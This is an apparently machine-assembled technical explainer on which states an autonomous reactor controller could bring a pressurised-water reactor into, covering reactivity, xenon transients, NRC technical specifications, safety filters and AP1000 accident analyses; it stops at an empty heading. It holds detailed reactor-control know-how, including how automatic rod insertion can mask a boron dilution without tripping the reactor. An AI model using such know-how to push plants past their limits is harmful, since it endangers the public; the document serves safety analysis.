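# Reachable operating states of an autonomous reactor controller and what they mean for plant safety

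## What states can a nuclear reactor be in, and which are permitted?

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in a chain reaction, and in a power station that heat makes steam to drive a turbine. Operators control the reactor by moving neutron-absorbing rods, changing the chemistry and flow of the coolant, and drawing more or less steam. An autonomous controller chooses and carries out these actions, including responses to failures, without a human operator. Each action changes the plant's condition and therefore which conditions it can reach next. The plant's reachable set is the set of all conditions it can enter within a given time. If the whole set lies inside the plant's limits, and the calculation is right, the controller cannot take the plant outside them in that time. Otherwise, the designer needs to know which part of the set lies outside the limits and what sequence of commands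 leads there.

The most common type of power reactor is the pressurised-water reactor. Ordinary water, at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure, carries heat out of the core and slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. Steam generators transfer the heat to a separate water circuit, which supplies steam to the turbine.

### The chain reaction

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, two or three new neutrons come out, along with about 200 million electronvolts of energy. The balance between neutrons gained and neutrons lost decides what the power does next. *System science and control techniques for harnessing nuclear energy* (2016), a review article on reactor control, expresses that balance through the multiplication factor k, the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost to absorption and leakage in the generation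 before. Reactivity, written ρ, measures how far k is from one:

ρ = (k − 1) / k

At zero reactivity the power holds steady. Positive reactivity makes it rise and negative reactivity makes it fall.

Nearly all the new neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear at once. For uranium-235, about 0.65 per cent come from the decay of fission fragments, between a few milliseconds and a few minutes later, and these delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable. A neutron in a water-cooled core lives for about 20 microseconds, so if every neutron were prompt, the power at k = 1.001 would double in about 14 milliseconds, too fast for any rod drive to respond. With the delayed neutrons included, the power takes more than half a minute to double. This holds only while reactivity stays well below 0.0065. Above that value, prompt neutrons alone sustain the growth, and the delayed neutrons no longer slow it.

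### What makes up a plant state

A plant state is the set of values, at one moment, of the quantities that determine how the reactor will behave next. In a pressurised-water reactor these include neutron power, the temperatures of fuel and coolant, pressure, rod positions, the concentration of boron in the coolant, and the amounts of two fission products, iodine-135 and xenon-135. These quantities change at very different speeds.

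Neutron power changes fastest, responding to a change in reactivity within seconds or less. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, are the usual means of changing reactivity quickly. Their effect depends on their position. According to the 2016 review, a rod changes reactivity very little per unit of travel when it is almost fully out or almost fully in, because there are few neutrons at the ends of the core for it to absorb. The same ten-step command can therefore change reactivity much more in mid-core than near the top.

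Temperatures and pressure follow over seconds to minutes, and they in turn affect reactivity. Hotter uranium nuclei vibrate faster, which widens the range of neutron energies at which they capture neutrons without splitting (Doppler broadening). Hotter water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons. Both effects normally reduce reactivity in a pressurised-water reactor, so a rise in power tends to limit itself. The same effects raise power without any rod movement when the turbine draws more steam, because the returning coolant is cooler and reactivity increases. If the overall temperature coefficient were positive, heating would increase reactivity, and a small rise in power would cause further rises.

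Boron, a neutron absorber that operators dissolve in the coolant as boric acid, controls reactivity over minutes to hours. Operators lower its concentration by adding pure water. Boron spreads throughout the coolant, so it acts evenly over the height of the core, unlike control rods. This makes it suitable for slow corrections, such as offsetting the gradual loss of reactivity as fuel burns up. However, water expands as it heats and carries boron out of the core, so a high boron concentration weakens the stabilising effect of coolant temperature.

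The amount of xenon-135 in a reactor changes over hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons far more strongly than any other common fission product, with a capture cross-section of about 2.65 million barns for slow neutrons, several thousand times that of uranium-235. Most of it comes from the decay of iodine-135, which has a half-life of about 6.6 hours. It is removed by its own decay, with a half-life of about 9.1 hours, and by capturing neutrons. When power drops, the captures drop at once, but the iodine already in the fuel keeps decaying into xenon, so the xenon level climbs for several hours before it falls. Two plants with the same power, temperature and pressure can therefore be in different states because one ran at full power yesterday and the other did not.

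The 2016 review illustrates this with the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In its account, the operator was lowering the power from 3,200 to 800 megawatts for a turbine test when xenon built up and the power fell to 30 megawatts. Withdrawing rods raised it only to about 200, so the intended 800 megawatts was in effect unreachable. When the rods were then inserted in an emergency, their graphite leading ends displaced water that had been absorbing neutrons, and the power rose to many times its rated level. Pressurised-water reactors do not have those rods or that design's tendency to gain reactivity when the coolant boils, but the effect of a command still depends on the plant state in which the controller issues it.

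Total power also hides how the power is spread over the height of the core. Axial offset measures this as the difference between the power in the upper and lower halves, as a share of the total:

axial offset = (P_top − P_bottom) / (P_top + P_bottom)

A core that makes 45 per cent of its power in the upper half and 55 per cent in the lower has an axial offset of −10 per cent. Rods enter a pressurised-water reactor from above, so inserting them shifts power towards the lower half. Fuel damage occurs where the local heat is greatest, so a lopsided core can have a dangerously hot region even when its total power is normal. Xenon builds up in whichever half has just lost power and can make the imbalance swing back and forth for a day or more.

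The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, therefore limits the imbalance in *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, its model rules for one large family of plants. The limit applies to the axial flux difference, which is the difference between normalised signals from neutron detectors beside the top and bottom halves of the core. It amounts to the axial offset multiplied by the fraction of full power, so an offset of 10 per cent at half power gives a flux difference of 5 per cent.

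### Plant modes

In the nuclear industry, "operating state" can also mean the plant's mode, such as power operation or cold shutdown. The NRC defines modes by reactivity, power, coolant temperature and whether the bolts on the reactor vessel's lid are tight. The values below are from the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Advanced Passive 1000 (AP1000) Plants*. The AP1000 is a recent Westinghouse design with a rated power of 3,400 megawatts of heat.

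| Mode | Name | k | Share of rated power | Average coolant temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | 0.99 or more | above 5% | not specified |
| 2 | Startup | 0.99 or more | 5% or less | not specified |
| 3 | Hot standby | below 0.99 | not specified | above 420 °F (216 °C) |
| 4 | Safe shutdown | below 0.99 | not specified | above 200 °F, up to 420 °F |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | below 0.99 | not specified | 200 °F (93 °C) or less |
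| 6 | Refuelling (lid bolts not all tight) | not specified | not specified | not specified |

In the model for older Westinghouse plants, mode 4 is called "hot shutdown" and starts at a suggested 350 °F, which each plant may replace with its own figure.

Each mode covers a wide range of plant states. Mode 1, for example, includes everything from 6 per cent power with heavy xenon to full power with the rods out. A controller can therefore stay in mode 1 and still exceed limits. Modes still matter to the analysis because many limits apply only in certain modes, so what is permitted changes when the plant changes mode.

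### The limits, from the inside out

Every US power reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set the limits on operation. They are governed by section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Technical specifications*). The rule includes several kinds of limit, which form layers together with the plant's normal targets. These layers are clearest for pressure.

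Innermost is the normal operating band, which is the control system's business and not one of the rule's categories. One specification in the NRC's public files, stamped 1982 and covering a pressurised-water reactor of 2,300 megawatts of heat, uses 2,235 psig and 575.4 °F as its reference pressure and average coolant temperature. (Psig means pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure.)

Limiting conditions for operation are the licence conditions that must hold while the plant runs normally. The rule describes them as the lowest performance levels of equipment that safe operation requires, but they also cover process variables. Under one of the rule's four criteria, a variable needs such a condition if it is a starting assumption in the analysis of an accident or transient that threatens a barrier against radioactive release. In an NRC training manual's example for a boiling-water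 reactor, if the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig, the specifications set that pressure as the limit. The other three criteria cover instruments that detect degradation of the coolant boundary, equipment that acts to limit an accident, and equipment that experience or risk analysis has shown to matter for safety.

The permitted region is the set of plant states in which every limiting condition for operation is met. It depends on equipment as well as on temperatures and pressures, so a plant with normal readings and a failed safety valve may be outside it. Its boundary can also change at each refuelling, because the model specifications put some limits in a separate report, and the licensee recalculates them for every new load of fuel. A plant that leaves the region does not have to shut down at once; the licensee may instead follow a permitted remedy within a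 set time. In one of the NRC's worked examples for the AP1000, the licensee has seven days to restore a faulty valve. If the valve is not restored in that time, the plant must be in hot standby within 6 hours and cold shutdown within 36. The seven-day period ordinarily starts when a senior licensed operator determines that the condition is not met, so a plant without operators would need some substitute for that step.

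Beyond the permitted region lie the protection setpoints, which the rule calls limiting safety system settings. When a measured value passes one, automatic equipment shuts the reactor down, an event known as a trip. In the 1982 specification the reactor trips at 109 per cent of rated power, at a pressure above 2,385 psig and at a pressure below 1,835 psig. Another of its trips depends on several variables at once. It acts when ΔT, the temperature rise of the coolant across the core, exceeds

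ΔT₀ × [1.1619 − 0.01035 (T − 575.4) + 0.0007978 (P − 2235) − f(ΔI)]

where ΔT₀ is the rise at rated power, T the average coolant temperature in °F, P the pressure in psig, and f(ΔI) a penalty that depends on the imbalance between the top and bottom of the core. At the reference temperature and pressure with no penalty, the trip comes at about 116 per cent of the rated temperature rise. Let the coolant run 5 °F hotter and the pressure fall by 100 psi, and it comes at 103 per cent. A penalty of 0.05 on top of that brings it to 98 per cent, so the plant would trip just short of full power.

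The boundary at which protection acts therefore depends on many variables together, and checking each reading against its own limit would miss it. Plants define this boundary differently. The protection table of another US plant, also in the NRC's files, includes a separate trip on axial power distribution.

The safety limits are the outermost limits. The rule defines them as limits on important process variables needed to protect the physical barriers that guard against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. Salem Study System's *TS 2.0 — Safety Limits and LSSS*, an unofficial draft study copy of the specifications for the Salem plant in New Jersey, gives a coolant pressure limit of 2,735 psig and a second limit on the combination of power, pressure and coolant temperature. If a plant exceeds a safety limit, the licensee must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, investigate, and wait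 for the NRC's authorisation before restarting.

The rule requires each setpoint to leave enough margin for automatic action to correct the situation before the plant reaches the safety limit. The margin is needed because instruments have errors, and pressure may keep rising while the trip circuits act and the rods fall. The 350 psi between 2,385 and 2,735 gives an idea of its size, though the two figures come from different plants. Part 53, a newer set of US rules for commercial reactors, also requires operating limits and limiting conditions for operation, according to the eCFR text, so the layered scheme is not limited to older designs.

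### Control and protection

The equipment that keeps a plant within its normal operating range is separate from the equipment that trips it. The 2016 review describes a modern arrangement with a control and monitoring system for non-safety functions, a protection and safety monitoring system for safety functions, and an analogue backup in case one software fault disables both. The control system continuously adjusts rods and valves to hold the plant at its targets. The protection system compares measurements with setpoints and intervenes only when a reading passes one. In this report, an autonomous controller replaces the operator and the control system, while the protection system stays in place with its own sensors and logic.

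### Automatic, remote and autonomous operation

Much of a conventional plant already runs automatically, but that does not make it autonomous. NRC's *Technical, Licensing, and Policy Considerations for Factory-Fabricated Micro-Reactors*, an enclosure to the staff paper SECY-24-0008, defines automation as the use of technology to perform a task without continuous operator input. The operator still supervises and can step in. An autonomous system achieves its functions independently of the operator, performs well under significant uncertainty for long periods with little or no communication, and compensates for failures without outside intervention.

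In remote operation, people still run the reactor. NRC's *Microreactor Activities Integration Tables* (2025), a staff document that is not an official agency position, places these operators outside the site boundary, possibly controlling several plants from one room.

The NRC staff note that the nuclear industry has no commonly accepted definition of "autonomous", so a designer may use the word for a system without artificial intelligence (AI) while a listener assumes that it includes AI. They also note that autonomy does not require elaborate automation. A very simple reactor with strong passive safety features might need no operator because there is little for one to do. The staff say AI raises a further issue because the automation could take actions that nobody assumed when designing and licensing the plant. In SECY-24-0008, they called the use of such automation to control safety-significant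 operations unresolved.

Reachable sets are of interest largely because of that concern. Engineers can list a conventional controller's intended responses and study them one by one. If the list may be incomplete, it makes sense to ask what the plant could do under any possible response.

### The reachable set

The reachable set is all the states the plant can enter within a given time span, from given starting states, under any allowed commands and disturbances. The allowed commands depend on the control authority, meaning the actuators the controller can move, with their ranges and maximum speeds. Disturbances are influences the controller does not choose, such as a change in grid demand at a plant that does load following, which means changing reactor power to match electricity demand.

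A chart with reactor power on the horizontal axis and axial offset on the vertical axis can show which states the plant could reach. If the controller can change power by at most 5 percentage points a minute, a plant now at 80 per cent power and zero offset could be anywhere from 75 to 85 per cent power within one minute, and anywhere from 60 to 100 per cent within four. Each change of power also shifts the axial offset, by an amount that depends on whether the controller used rods or boron, so the possible states spread vertically as well as horizontally. These states form the reachable set, which grows with time. If part of the set lies outside the permitted region on the chart, the plant could reach a state that is not permitted. A real plant needs an axis for every quantity in its state. The time span also matters a great deal, because a reachable set that stays inside the permitted region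 for ten minutes may extend beyond it after ten hours, once the xenon has responded.

The size of the set of reachable states also depends on what the controller may do. The set is largest if the controller may issue any command that its actuators allow. A controller that follows a fixed policy, the rule by which it turns measurements into commands, reaches only some of those states, and without disturbances it follows a single path from each starting point. Alternatively, a safety filter may check every command first, passing it only if the plant can still be kept within limits afterwards and otherwise substituting another. These reachable sets can be very different even for the same plant and limits, so a safety claim based on one does not automatically hold for the others.

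## Which states can an autonomous controller bring the reactor into?

The states an autonomous controller can bring the reactor into depend on its authority over the actuators, the plant's starting state, possible disturbances, the time allowed, and its control policy. A controller that can only adjust the boron concentration has less authority than one that also moves the control rods. A plant near the end of its fuel cycle has less excess reactivity than the same plant just after refuelling.

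Control engineers describe the plant by an equation for its rate of change:

ds/dt = f(s, u, d)

The plant's starting state, together with the controller's commands and the disturbances over time, determines every later state. *Traffic Abstractions of Nonlinear Homogeneous Event-Triggered Control Systems* (2020), a control-theory paper, distinguishes the states a system can occupy at one instant from the "flowpipe" of states it passes through over an interval. A safety claim has to cover the whole interval, because a plant that ends within its limits may have gone outside them earlier.

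### Three reachable sets

The any-command set contains every state the plant can enter if the controller may issue any command within its authority at any moment. For starting states S₀, allowed commands U, possible disturbances D and a time span T, it is

R = { s(t) : s(0) in S₀, u(t) in U, d(t) in D, 0 ≤ t ≤ T }

This bound holds whatever the controller's software does, whether because of programming errors, bad training or an intruder, provided the intruder can move only the same actuators. The analyst must still trust the plant model, the ranges of starting states and disturbances, and the limits on the actuators. An actuator speed limit counts only if the drive hardware or a separate interlock enforces it, since a limit in the controller's own code can fail along with the code.

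The policy set contains the states the plant can enter when the commands come from one policy, u = π(y), where y stands for the measurements. It lies inside the any-command set as long as the policy's commands stay within U. It also depends on assumptions that the any-command set does not need, namely that the installed software is the version analysed, that it computes what the analysis assumed, and that measurement errors stay within stated bounds. Retraining the controller creates a new policy and therefore a new set.

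The filtered set contains the states the plant can enter when a safety filter checks the policy's commands. The analyst does not have to trust the policy, but must trust the filter's plant model, its estimate of the current state, its substitute commands, and its ability to override the controller. The filtered set is normally the smallest, because the filter blocks the excursions that matter for safety. It can still include states outside the policy set, because a substitute command may take the plant to a low power that the policy's own commands would never reach. The filtered set therefore needs its own calculation.

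*Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) gives an idea of how much it matters whether a neural network controls the reactor alone or with an optimiser. The networks were trained to imitate an optimiser that plans boration and dilution 30 minutes ahead in a simulated pressurised-water reactor. Over 1,000 simulated runs of 48 hours, the networks acting alone met the limits in 92 to 98 per cent of runs, depending on the design. The main limit was an axial offset within 5 percentage points of its target. When the optimiser used the network's output only as a first guess and solved for the command itself, 99.6 to 100 per cent of runs met the limits. These figures come from a sample of runs, so they do not bound the reachable states under either arrangement, and an unsimulated run could still break the limits.

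The commands a filter can safely pass also change with the plant state. *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022) tracks the region of admissible setpoints through a simulated 40 per cent drop in power. The requested setpoint was well inside the region at first but later reached its boundary. At 700 seconds the researchers lowered one minimum-temperature limit, and the region grew again. Adding noise to the sensor signals shrank the region considerably.

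### What each actuator can do

**Turbine demand.** In a pressurised-water reactor, the turbine's demand for steam largely sets the reactor's steady power, because coolant temperature affects reactivity. NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text, explains that power follows the turbine without any rod movement, provided that warmer coolant reduces reactivity. A controller with authority over the turbine can therefore reach states across most of the power range. The coolant temperature changes too. The manual's example uses coefficients of −20 pcm per °F of coolant temperature and −10 pcm per percentage point of power, where 1 pcm is a reactivity of 0.00001. If the load falls from 60 to 50 per cent and the rods don't move, the coolant ends up 5 °F hotter.

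The speed of the turbine valves limits how fast these changes can happen. NRC training transients include a ramp from 100 to 50 per cent at 5 percentage points a minute and a rapid drop from 100 to 15 per cent. Steam leaks and flow through the dump valves, which send steam straight to the condenser, also load the reactor, so limiting the turbine does not limit all steam demand.

At many plants the grid operator sets the demand, so demand is a disturbance rather than a command. This doesn't change the any-command set, which covers every allowed value of both commands and disturbances, but the controller can use only its commands to steer the plant back. Beja-Battais and colleagues show one failure in which power was rising about 15 hours into the run when the schedule suddenly required a decrease. With the network acting alone, the axial offset fell below −5 per cent.

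**Control rods.** If the controller withdraws rods while turbine demand stays fixed, power rises briefly, the coolant warms, and the plant settles at its old power and a higher temperature. By moving rods, the controller can therefore reach hotter and cooler states at a given power, as well as states with a lopsided power distribution. The rod-control chapter of NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes an automatic system that compares the coolant temperature with a target based on turbine load, then moves the rods in a direction set by the sign of the difference and at a speed set by its size. Only the control banks, the groups of rods that regulate temperature, can move automatically. Operators withdraw the shutdown banks by hand before start-up, and these stay fully out.

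Rod insertion limits keep the rods above a minimum height, which rises with power, so that enough absorber remains outside the core to shut it down. The manual describes these limits as operating restrictions. Unless a device physically blocks further insertion, states below the limits still belong to the any-command set. A diagram in a brochure by Framatome (2025), a French reactor supplier, shows "motion authorization signals" in the rod control system. Such signals can shrink the any-command set only if the autonomous controller cannot generate or bypass them.

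Boration and dilution can change reactivity greatly without directly distorting the power distribution. In the model that Beja-Battais and colleagues use, the controller commands only boron, and a separate rule moves the rods in response to coolant temperature. Dilution therefore warms the coolant, which causes the rods to go in and shifts the axial offset. The optimiser's settings limit dilution to 10 kilograms a second and boration to 3, so a bound on the reachable states that relies on these limits needs pumps or valves that enforce them.

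Dilution also becomes much less effective when little boron remains, because replacing some of the coolant with pure water removes boron in proportion to its concentration. The new water must first pass through the make-up system, which delays its effect. At boron concentrations above roughly 1,400 parts per million (ppm), according to the NRC manual, warmer coolant adds reactivity. Fuel temperature still stabilises the reactor above that level, but the plant is less stable than at lower concentrations.

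**Coolant flow.** With power held constant, the temperature rise across the core is inversely proportional to the flow. In the 1982 specification quoted earlier, the reactor trips when that rise reaches about 116 per cent of its rated value, at the reference temperature and pressure. A plant at full power would therefore trip if its flow fell to about 86 per cent of the rated value. In a boiling-water reactor, changing the flow is also a normal way to change power, because faster flow sweeps steam bubbles out of the core, which adds reactivity. Beja-Battais and colleagues' controller cannot change the flow, and their results hold only while something else keeps it constant.

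**Control drums.** Some microreactors use rotating drums at the edge of the core, each with a neutron absorber on one side. Turning the absorber away from the core raises reactivity. Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulate the 22-megawatt Holos-Quad design, which has eight drums, and give the reactivity of a drum turned through an angle θ as

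ρ(θ) = (ρ_max / 2) (1 − cos θ), with ρ_max = 511 pcm

A drum has the most effect halfway round, where turning it one degree adds about 4.5 pcm of reactivity. Tunkle and colleagues cap the speed at 0.5 degrees a second and cite an industry constraint of less than 1 degree a second. If the formula applies to each drum separately, all eight turning together at the cap near mid-turn would add about 18 pcm a second. At that rate, they would take about 27 seconds to add 480 pcm, this reactor's delayed-neutron fraction. Above that level, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the growth in power. Rising temperatures would oppose the change, and the drums may not start near mid-turn, but the speed cap alone does not exclude states above that level from the any-command set. Moving the drums separately could also tilt the power towards one side of the core, which the study's single-point model cannot represent.

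### Halving the power

Xenon can alter the reachable set for hours after a command. Take a plant that has run at full power for about two days, long enough for iodine and xenon to settle, and cut its power to 50 per cent. At 5 percentage points a minute this takes ten minutes, short enough to treat as instantaneous. *Physics-Informed Unit Commitment Framework for Nuclear Reactors* (2025), which schedules reactors on a power grid, treats the whole core as one point and uses these balances:

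dI/dt = γ_I Σ_f φ − λ_I I

dX/dt = γ_X Σ_f φ + λ_I I − λ_X X − σ_X φ X

I and X are the concentrations of iodine-135 and xenon-135. φ is the neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing a square centimetre each second, and is proportional to power. Σ_f φ is the fission rate per unit volume. The terms are the gains and losses described earlier, plus the small share of xenon that fission produces directly.

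| Constant | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| γ_I, iodine per fission | 0.059 | NRC (yield of tellurium-135, which becomes iodine within minutes) |
| γ_X, xenon per fission | 0.003 | NRC |
| λ_I, iodine decay | 0.1050 per hour | NRC half-life of 6.6 hours |
| λ_X, xenon decay | 0.0762 per hour | NRC half-life of 9.1 hours |
| σ_X, xenon capture | 2.6 million barns | NRC |
| ν, neutrons per fission | 2.43 | NRC |
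| φ at full power | 3 × 10¹³ per cm² per second | assumed |
| p_eff | 0.8 | assumed |

The last constant converts xenon concentration into a reactivity change. *Xenon and Samarium Tables* (Occhipinti, 1965) expresses xenon as A, the number of neutrons it absorbs per neutron produced by fission, and gives the reactivity change as −(A − A₀)/p_eff. A₀ is the starting value of A, and p_eff is roughly the chance that a new neutron slows down without being absorbed or escaping. In the symbols above, A = σ_X X / (ν Σ_f), and Σ_f cancels from the final result.

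With t in hours after the cut, the solution is

X(t) / X(0) = 0.824 + 1.523 e^(−0.1050 t) − 1.347 e^(−0.2166 t)

| Hours after the cut | Iodine (% of starting level) | Xenon (% of starting level) | Reactivity change from xenon (pcm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 91 | 118 | −460 |
| 4 | 83 | 126 | −650 |
| 6 | 77 | 127 | −670 |
| 8 | 72 | 124 | −610 |
| 12 | 64 | 116 | −390 |
| 16 | 59 | 107 | −160 |
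| 20 | 56 | 99 | +20 |
| 24 | 54 | 94 | +150 |

After a cut to half power, xenon peaks at about 5.4 hours, 27 per cent above its starting level, and eventually settles at 82 per cent of that level. The US Department of Energy handbook *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) puts the peak at roughly 7 to 8 hours, but the equations put it within about 5.5 hours for any full-power flux between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. For a complete shutdown, the equations give 8.3 hours, in line with the 8 or 9 hours in the NRC manual. The handbook's figure for a half-power cut therefore looks too late.

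The height of the peak depends strongly on the assumed flux. The extra xenon is worth about 150 pcm at a flux of 10¹³ and about 1,050 pcm at 5 × 10¹³. The nuclear constants matter less. Using the constants from the microreactor study raises the peak only from 27 to 28 per cent above the starting level.

To hold the plant at 50 per cent, a controller must offset these changes. At the manual's −10 pcm per percentage point, the fuel adds about 500 pcm as it cools during the cut, so the controller first inserts rods or adds boron. Over the next five hours, as xenon builds up, it must withdraw rods or dilute boron to reverse that 500 pcm and add about 180 pcm more. The reactor stays in balance, but now partly because of xenon that will not last.

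If the controller returns the reactor to full power at hour 6, it needs another 500 pcm of reactivity to offset the warming fuel. The higher flux then burns away xenon, which releases about 360 pcm in the first hour and about 930 pcm in just over seven hours, as xenon falls to 90 per cent of its original level. The controller must remove that reactivity. If it does nothing and the turbine load stays fixed, the coolant warms by about 18 °F in the first hour, at 20 pcm per °F. A full-power plant that started at the reference temperature and pressure would then trip after about 50 minutes under the combined trip formula in the 1982 specification.

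### When there is no way back

The same cut has different effects at different points in the fuel cycle. Designers build extra reactivity into fresh fuel. *FissionReady* (2026), a paper on small reactors that power data centres, calls this excess reactivity. Boron offsets much of it at first, but late in the cycle little boron remains and the rods are almost fully out.

Suppose, for illustration, that the coolant circuit holds 250,000 kilograms and each ppm of boron is worth 10 pcm. Dilution at 10 kilograms a second initially removes about 14 per cent of the boron per hour. At 1,000 ppm, this adds about 1,440 pcm of reactivity an hour, well above the 330 pcm an hour that xenon removes just after the cut. At 50 ppm, it adds only 72 pcm an hour, which is less than xenon removes.

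In the 50 ppm case, the rods are already out at full power. A controller that dilutes as fast as it can from the moment of the cut adds about 270 pcm of reactivity by the xenon peak, but xenon has removed about 680 pcm by then. The 410 pcm shortfall is equivalent to about 41 percentage points of power, so with the coolant at constant temperature, the plant can reach at most about 59 per cent power at the peak. If it stays at half power, it cannot reach full power again until about 12 hours after the cut. Raising power part of the way sooner would burn some xenon and shorten the wait.

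Reducing power further eases the shortage of reactivity at first and then makes it worse. Each percentage point of reduction immediately adds about 10 pcm as the fuel cools. But the halving removes about 14 pcm per point at the xenon peak, and a complete shutdown removes about 22. A controller that keeps lowering power to cover the shortage can therefore become unable to keep the reactor running, much as the Chernobyl operator found. *Xenon Summary*, a page from the same Department of Energy handbook, uses the term "xenon dead time" for the period when a reactor cannot overcome its xenon. According to the NRC manual, a restart late in the fuel cycle may have to wait for the xenon to decay.

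Losing access to full power for half a day is mainly a commercial problem. The safety concern is that the controller can bring the plant into a state where every reading is within limits but no permitted command will keep them all there. Suppose the controller has just returned the reactor to full power at the xenon peak, with the rods at their insertion limit and the coolant 3 °F below its temperature limit. Xenon burn-off adds about 7 pcm of reactivity a minute, enough to warm the coolant by 1 °F roughly every three minutes, so the coolant will reach its limit in about nine minutes. If new boron takes ten minutes to reach the core, it will arrive too late. Inserting the rods further would break the insertion limit. Lowering turbine demand would warm the coolant more, and raising it would take the reactor above its rated power.

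Such states belong to the backward reachable set of the forbidden region, which is the set of states from which no action can keep the plant out of that region. The controller may reach them through commands that were each permitted when it issued them. It therefore has to avoid these states as well as the limits, which in the xenon example means planning hours ahead.

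## Why does it matter where the controller goes if the reactor can shut itself down?

A reactor's protection system has its own sensors and logic, so it can drop the rods whatever the controller is doing. In the safety report, which shows a regulator how the plant behaves in accidents, designers assume that the control system issues a harmful command, choose pessimistic values for uncertain quantities, and calculate whether dropping the rods ends the event in time. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, for another pressurised-water design, attributes uncontrolled rod withdrawal to a control system malfunction. If these calculations cover the worst command, it seems not to matter whether a bad policy, a software error or an intruder issued it, and nobody needs to know the controller's reachable set.

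For fast events this argument largely holds, as two analyses of the AP1000 illustrate.

### Rod withdrawal and boron dilution

*Markup of DCD Revision 18* (Ziesing, 2011), submitted to the NRC, includes Westinghouse's analysis of a control system that keeps withdrawing control rods while the reactor is at power. The main danger is that a film of steam forms on the fuel rods and insulates them from the water. Engineers track this with the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR), the heat flux at which the film would form divided by the actual heat flux. The lower limit at full power is 1.50, where the actual heat flux is a third below the level that would form the film.

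Westinghouse examined a range of withdrawal rates, the highest of which exceeded what two rod banks could produce at full speed. It assumed that the high-flux trip acts only at 118 per cent power and that the most effective rod sticks outside the core when the others fall.

| | Fast withdrawal | Slow withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity added per second | 75 pcm | 3 pcm |
| Trip that acts | High neutron flux | Overtemperature ΔT |
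| Plant reaches the setpoint | 6.6 s | 524.4 s |
| Rods begin to fall | 7.5 s | 526.4 s |
| DNBR is lowest | 7.7 s | 526.7 s |
| Reactivity added by the setpoint (rate × time) | about 500 pcm | about 1,570 pcm |

In the fast case, the fuel has little time to pass its extra heat to the water before the rods fall. In the slow case, the coolant warms for almost nine minutes, until the plant reaches the combined temperature and pressure trip described earlier. The DNBR stays above its limit at every rate examined.

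The physics of the core can also limit a rise in power. In an earlier revision of the same analysis, in Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document*, rods are withdrawn at 10 per cent power with strong temperature feedback, and power levels off at about 35 per cent even without a trip. Rods that start at their insertion limit can add only a limited amount of reactivity.

Boron dilution is slower. Westinghouse assumes two make-up pumps add 200 gallons of pure water a minute to coolant containing 1,080 ppm of boron, although only one normally runs. This adds 0.5 to 0.8 pcm of reactivity a second. If the rods are under manual control, power and temperature rise and the reactor trips after 180 seconds, according to Ziesing's table. The trip signal also shuts off the pure water, which stops by 395 seconds. Dilution would have to continue for at least 325 minutes after the trip to use up the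 shutdown margin, the reactivity by which the inserted rods hold the reactor below a self-sustaining chain reaction.

Westinghouse predicts that the reactor will not trip if the rods are under automatic control. The rod controller responds to the warming coolant by inserting rods, which cancels the reactivity added by the dilution. Power and temperature stay close to normal while the plant loses the rod worth it would need for a shutdown. Alarms warn that the rods are too low and the power distribution is skewed, and Westinghouse relies on the operator to stop the dilution. The operator has at least 328 minutes between the final rod alarm and the loss of shutdown margin.

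A short calculation reproduces that time. In well-mixed coolant, the time for boron to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

t = (M / m) ln(C₀ / C₁)

where M is the mass of coolant and m the mass of pure water added per minute. Westinghouse's coolant volume is 8,126 cubic feet, and the boron must fall by 841 ppm, to 239. Taking the hot coolant as 0.72 times as dense as the make-up water, M/m is about 219 minutes and t about 330.

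That is ample time for a person to respond. The NRC's *Nonconservative Inputs for Boron Dilution Event Analysis* (1993) gives 15 minutes as the minimum warning time for operators to stop a dilution in a shut-down plant. But NRC staff have declined to assume that operators will notice a dilution without a distinct alarm. In a plant without operators, the controller inserting the rods may also be the only thing that can respond to the alarm. The protection system does not limit the reachable states in this case, because the dangerous change does not affect any reading that would trip the reactor.

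### The state in which the accident begins

Accident analyses assume that the plant starts within its limiting conditions for operation. For example, the levelling-off at 35 per cent power depends on the rods starting no deeper than their insertion limit. If the controller had first inserted them deeper, it could add more reactivity by withdrawing them.

The severity of a rod ejection depends on the same limit. In this accident, the housing of a rod drive breaks and coolant pressure throws the rod out of the core in about a tenth of a second. The controller sets how deep the rod is before the break, though it doesn't cause the break. For full power at the start of the fuel cycle, Ziesing's tables give the ejected rod a worth of 370 pcm, below the assumed delayed-neutron fraction of 490 pcm. The fuel at the hottest point reaches 181 calories per gram, below Westinghouse's limit of 200. At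 zero power, where the insertion limits let rods go deeper, the ejected rod adds 650 pcm. Prompt neutrons alone can then sustain the power rise, but the fuel starts with much less heat and reaches only 104 calories per gram.

If a controller ran the reactor at full power with the rods inserted to the depth allowed at zero power, it would combine the more effective rod with the hotter fuel, which neither calculation covers. The plant raises an alarm when the rods approach the limit, and operators are instructed to add boron, but rod depth alone does not trip the reactor.

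The analyses also assume that other control systems keep working. According to *Transient and Accident Analyses*, part of NRC's AP1000 evaluation, Westinghouse assumed that feedwater control continues during events, such as rod withdrawal, that do not begin with a feedwater fault, a loss of AC power or a turbine trip. This is reasonable if separate equipment controls the rods and the feedwater. A single autonomous controller in charge of both could issue bad commands to them at the same time. The reactor trips might still protect the fuel, but an analysis of rod withdrawal alone does not establish that.

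While the plant is outside the permitted region, the accident analysis may no longer apply to it. Such an excursion is not itself an accident, and the licence allows time to correct it. But if a controller often takes the plant outside the region without causing a trip, the designer can no longer rely on excursions being rare.

### States that trip late or not at all

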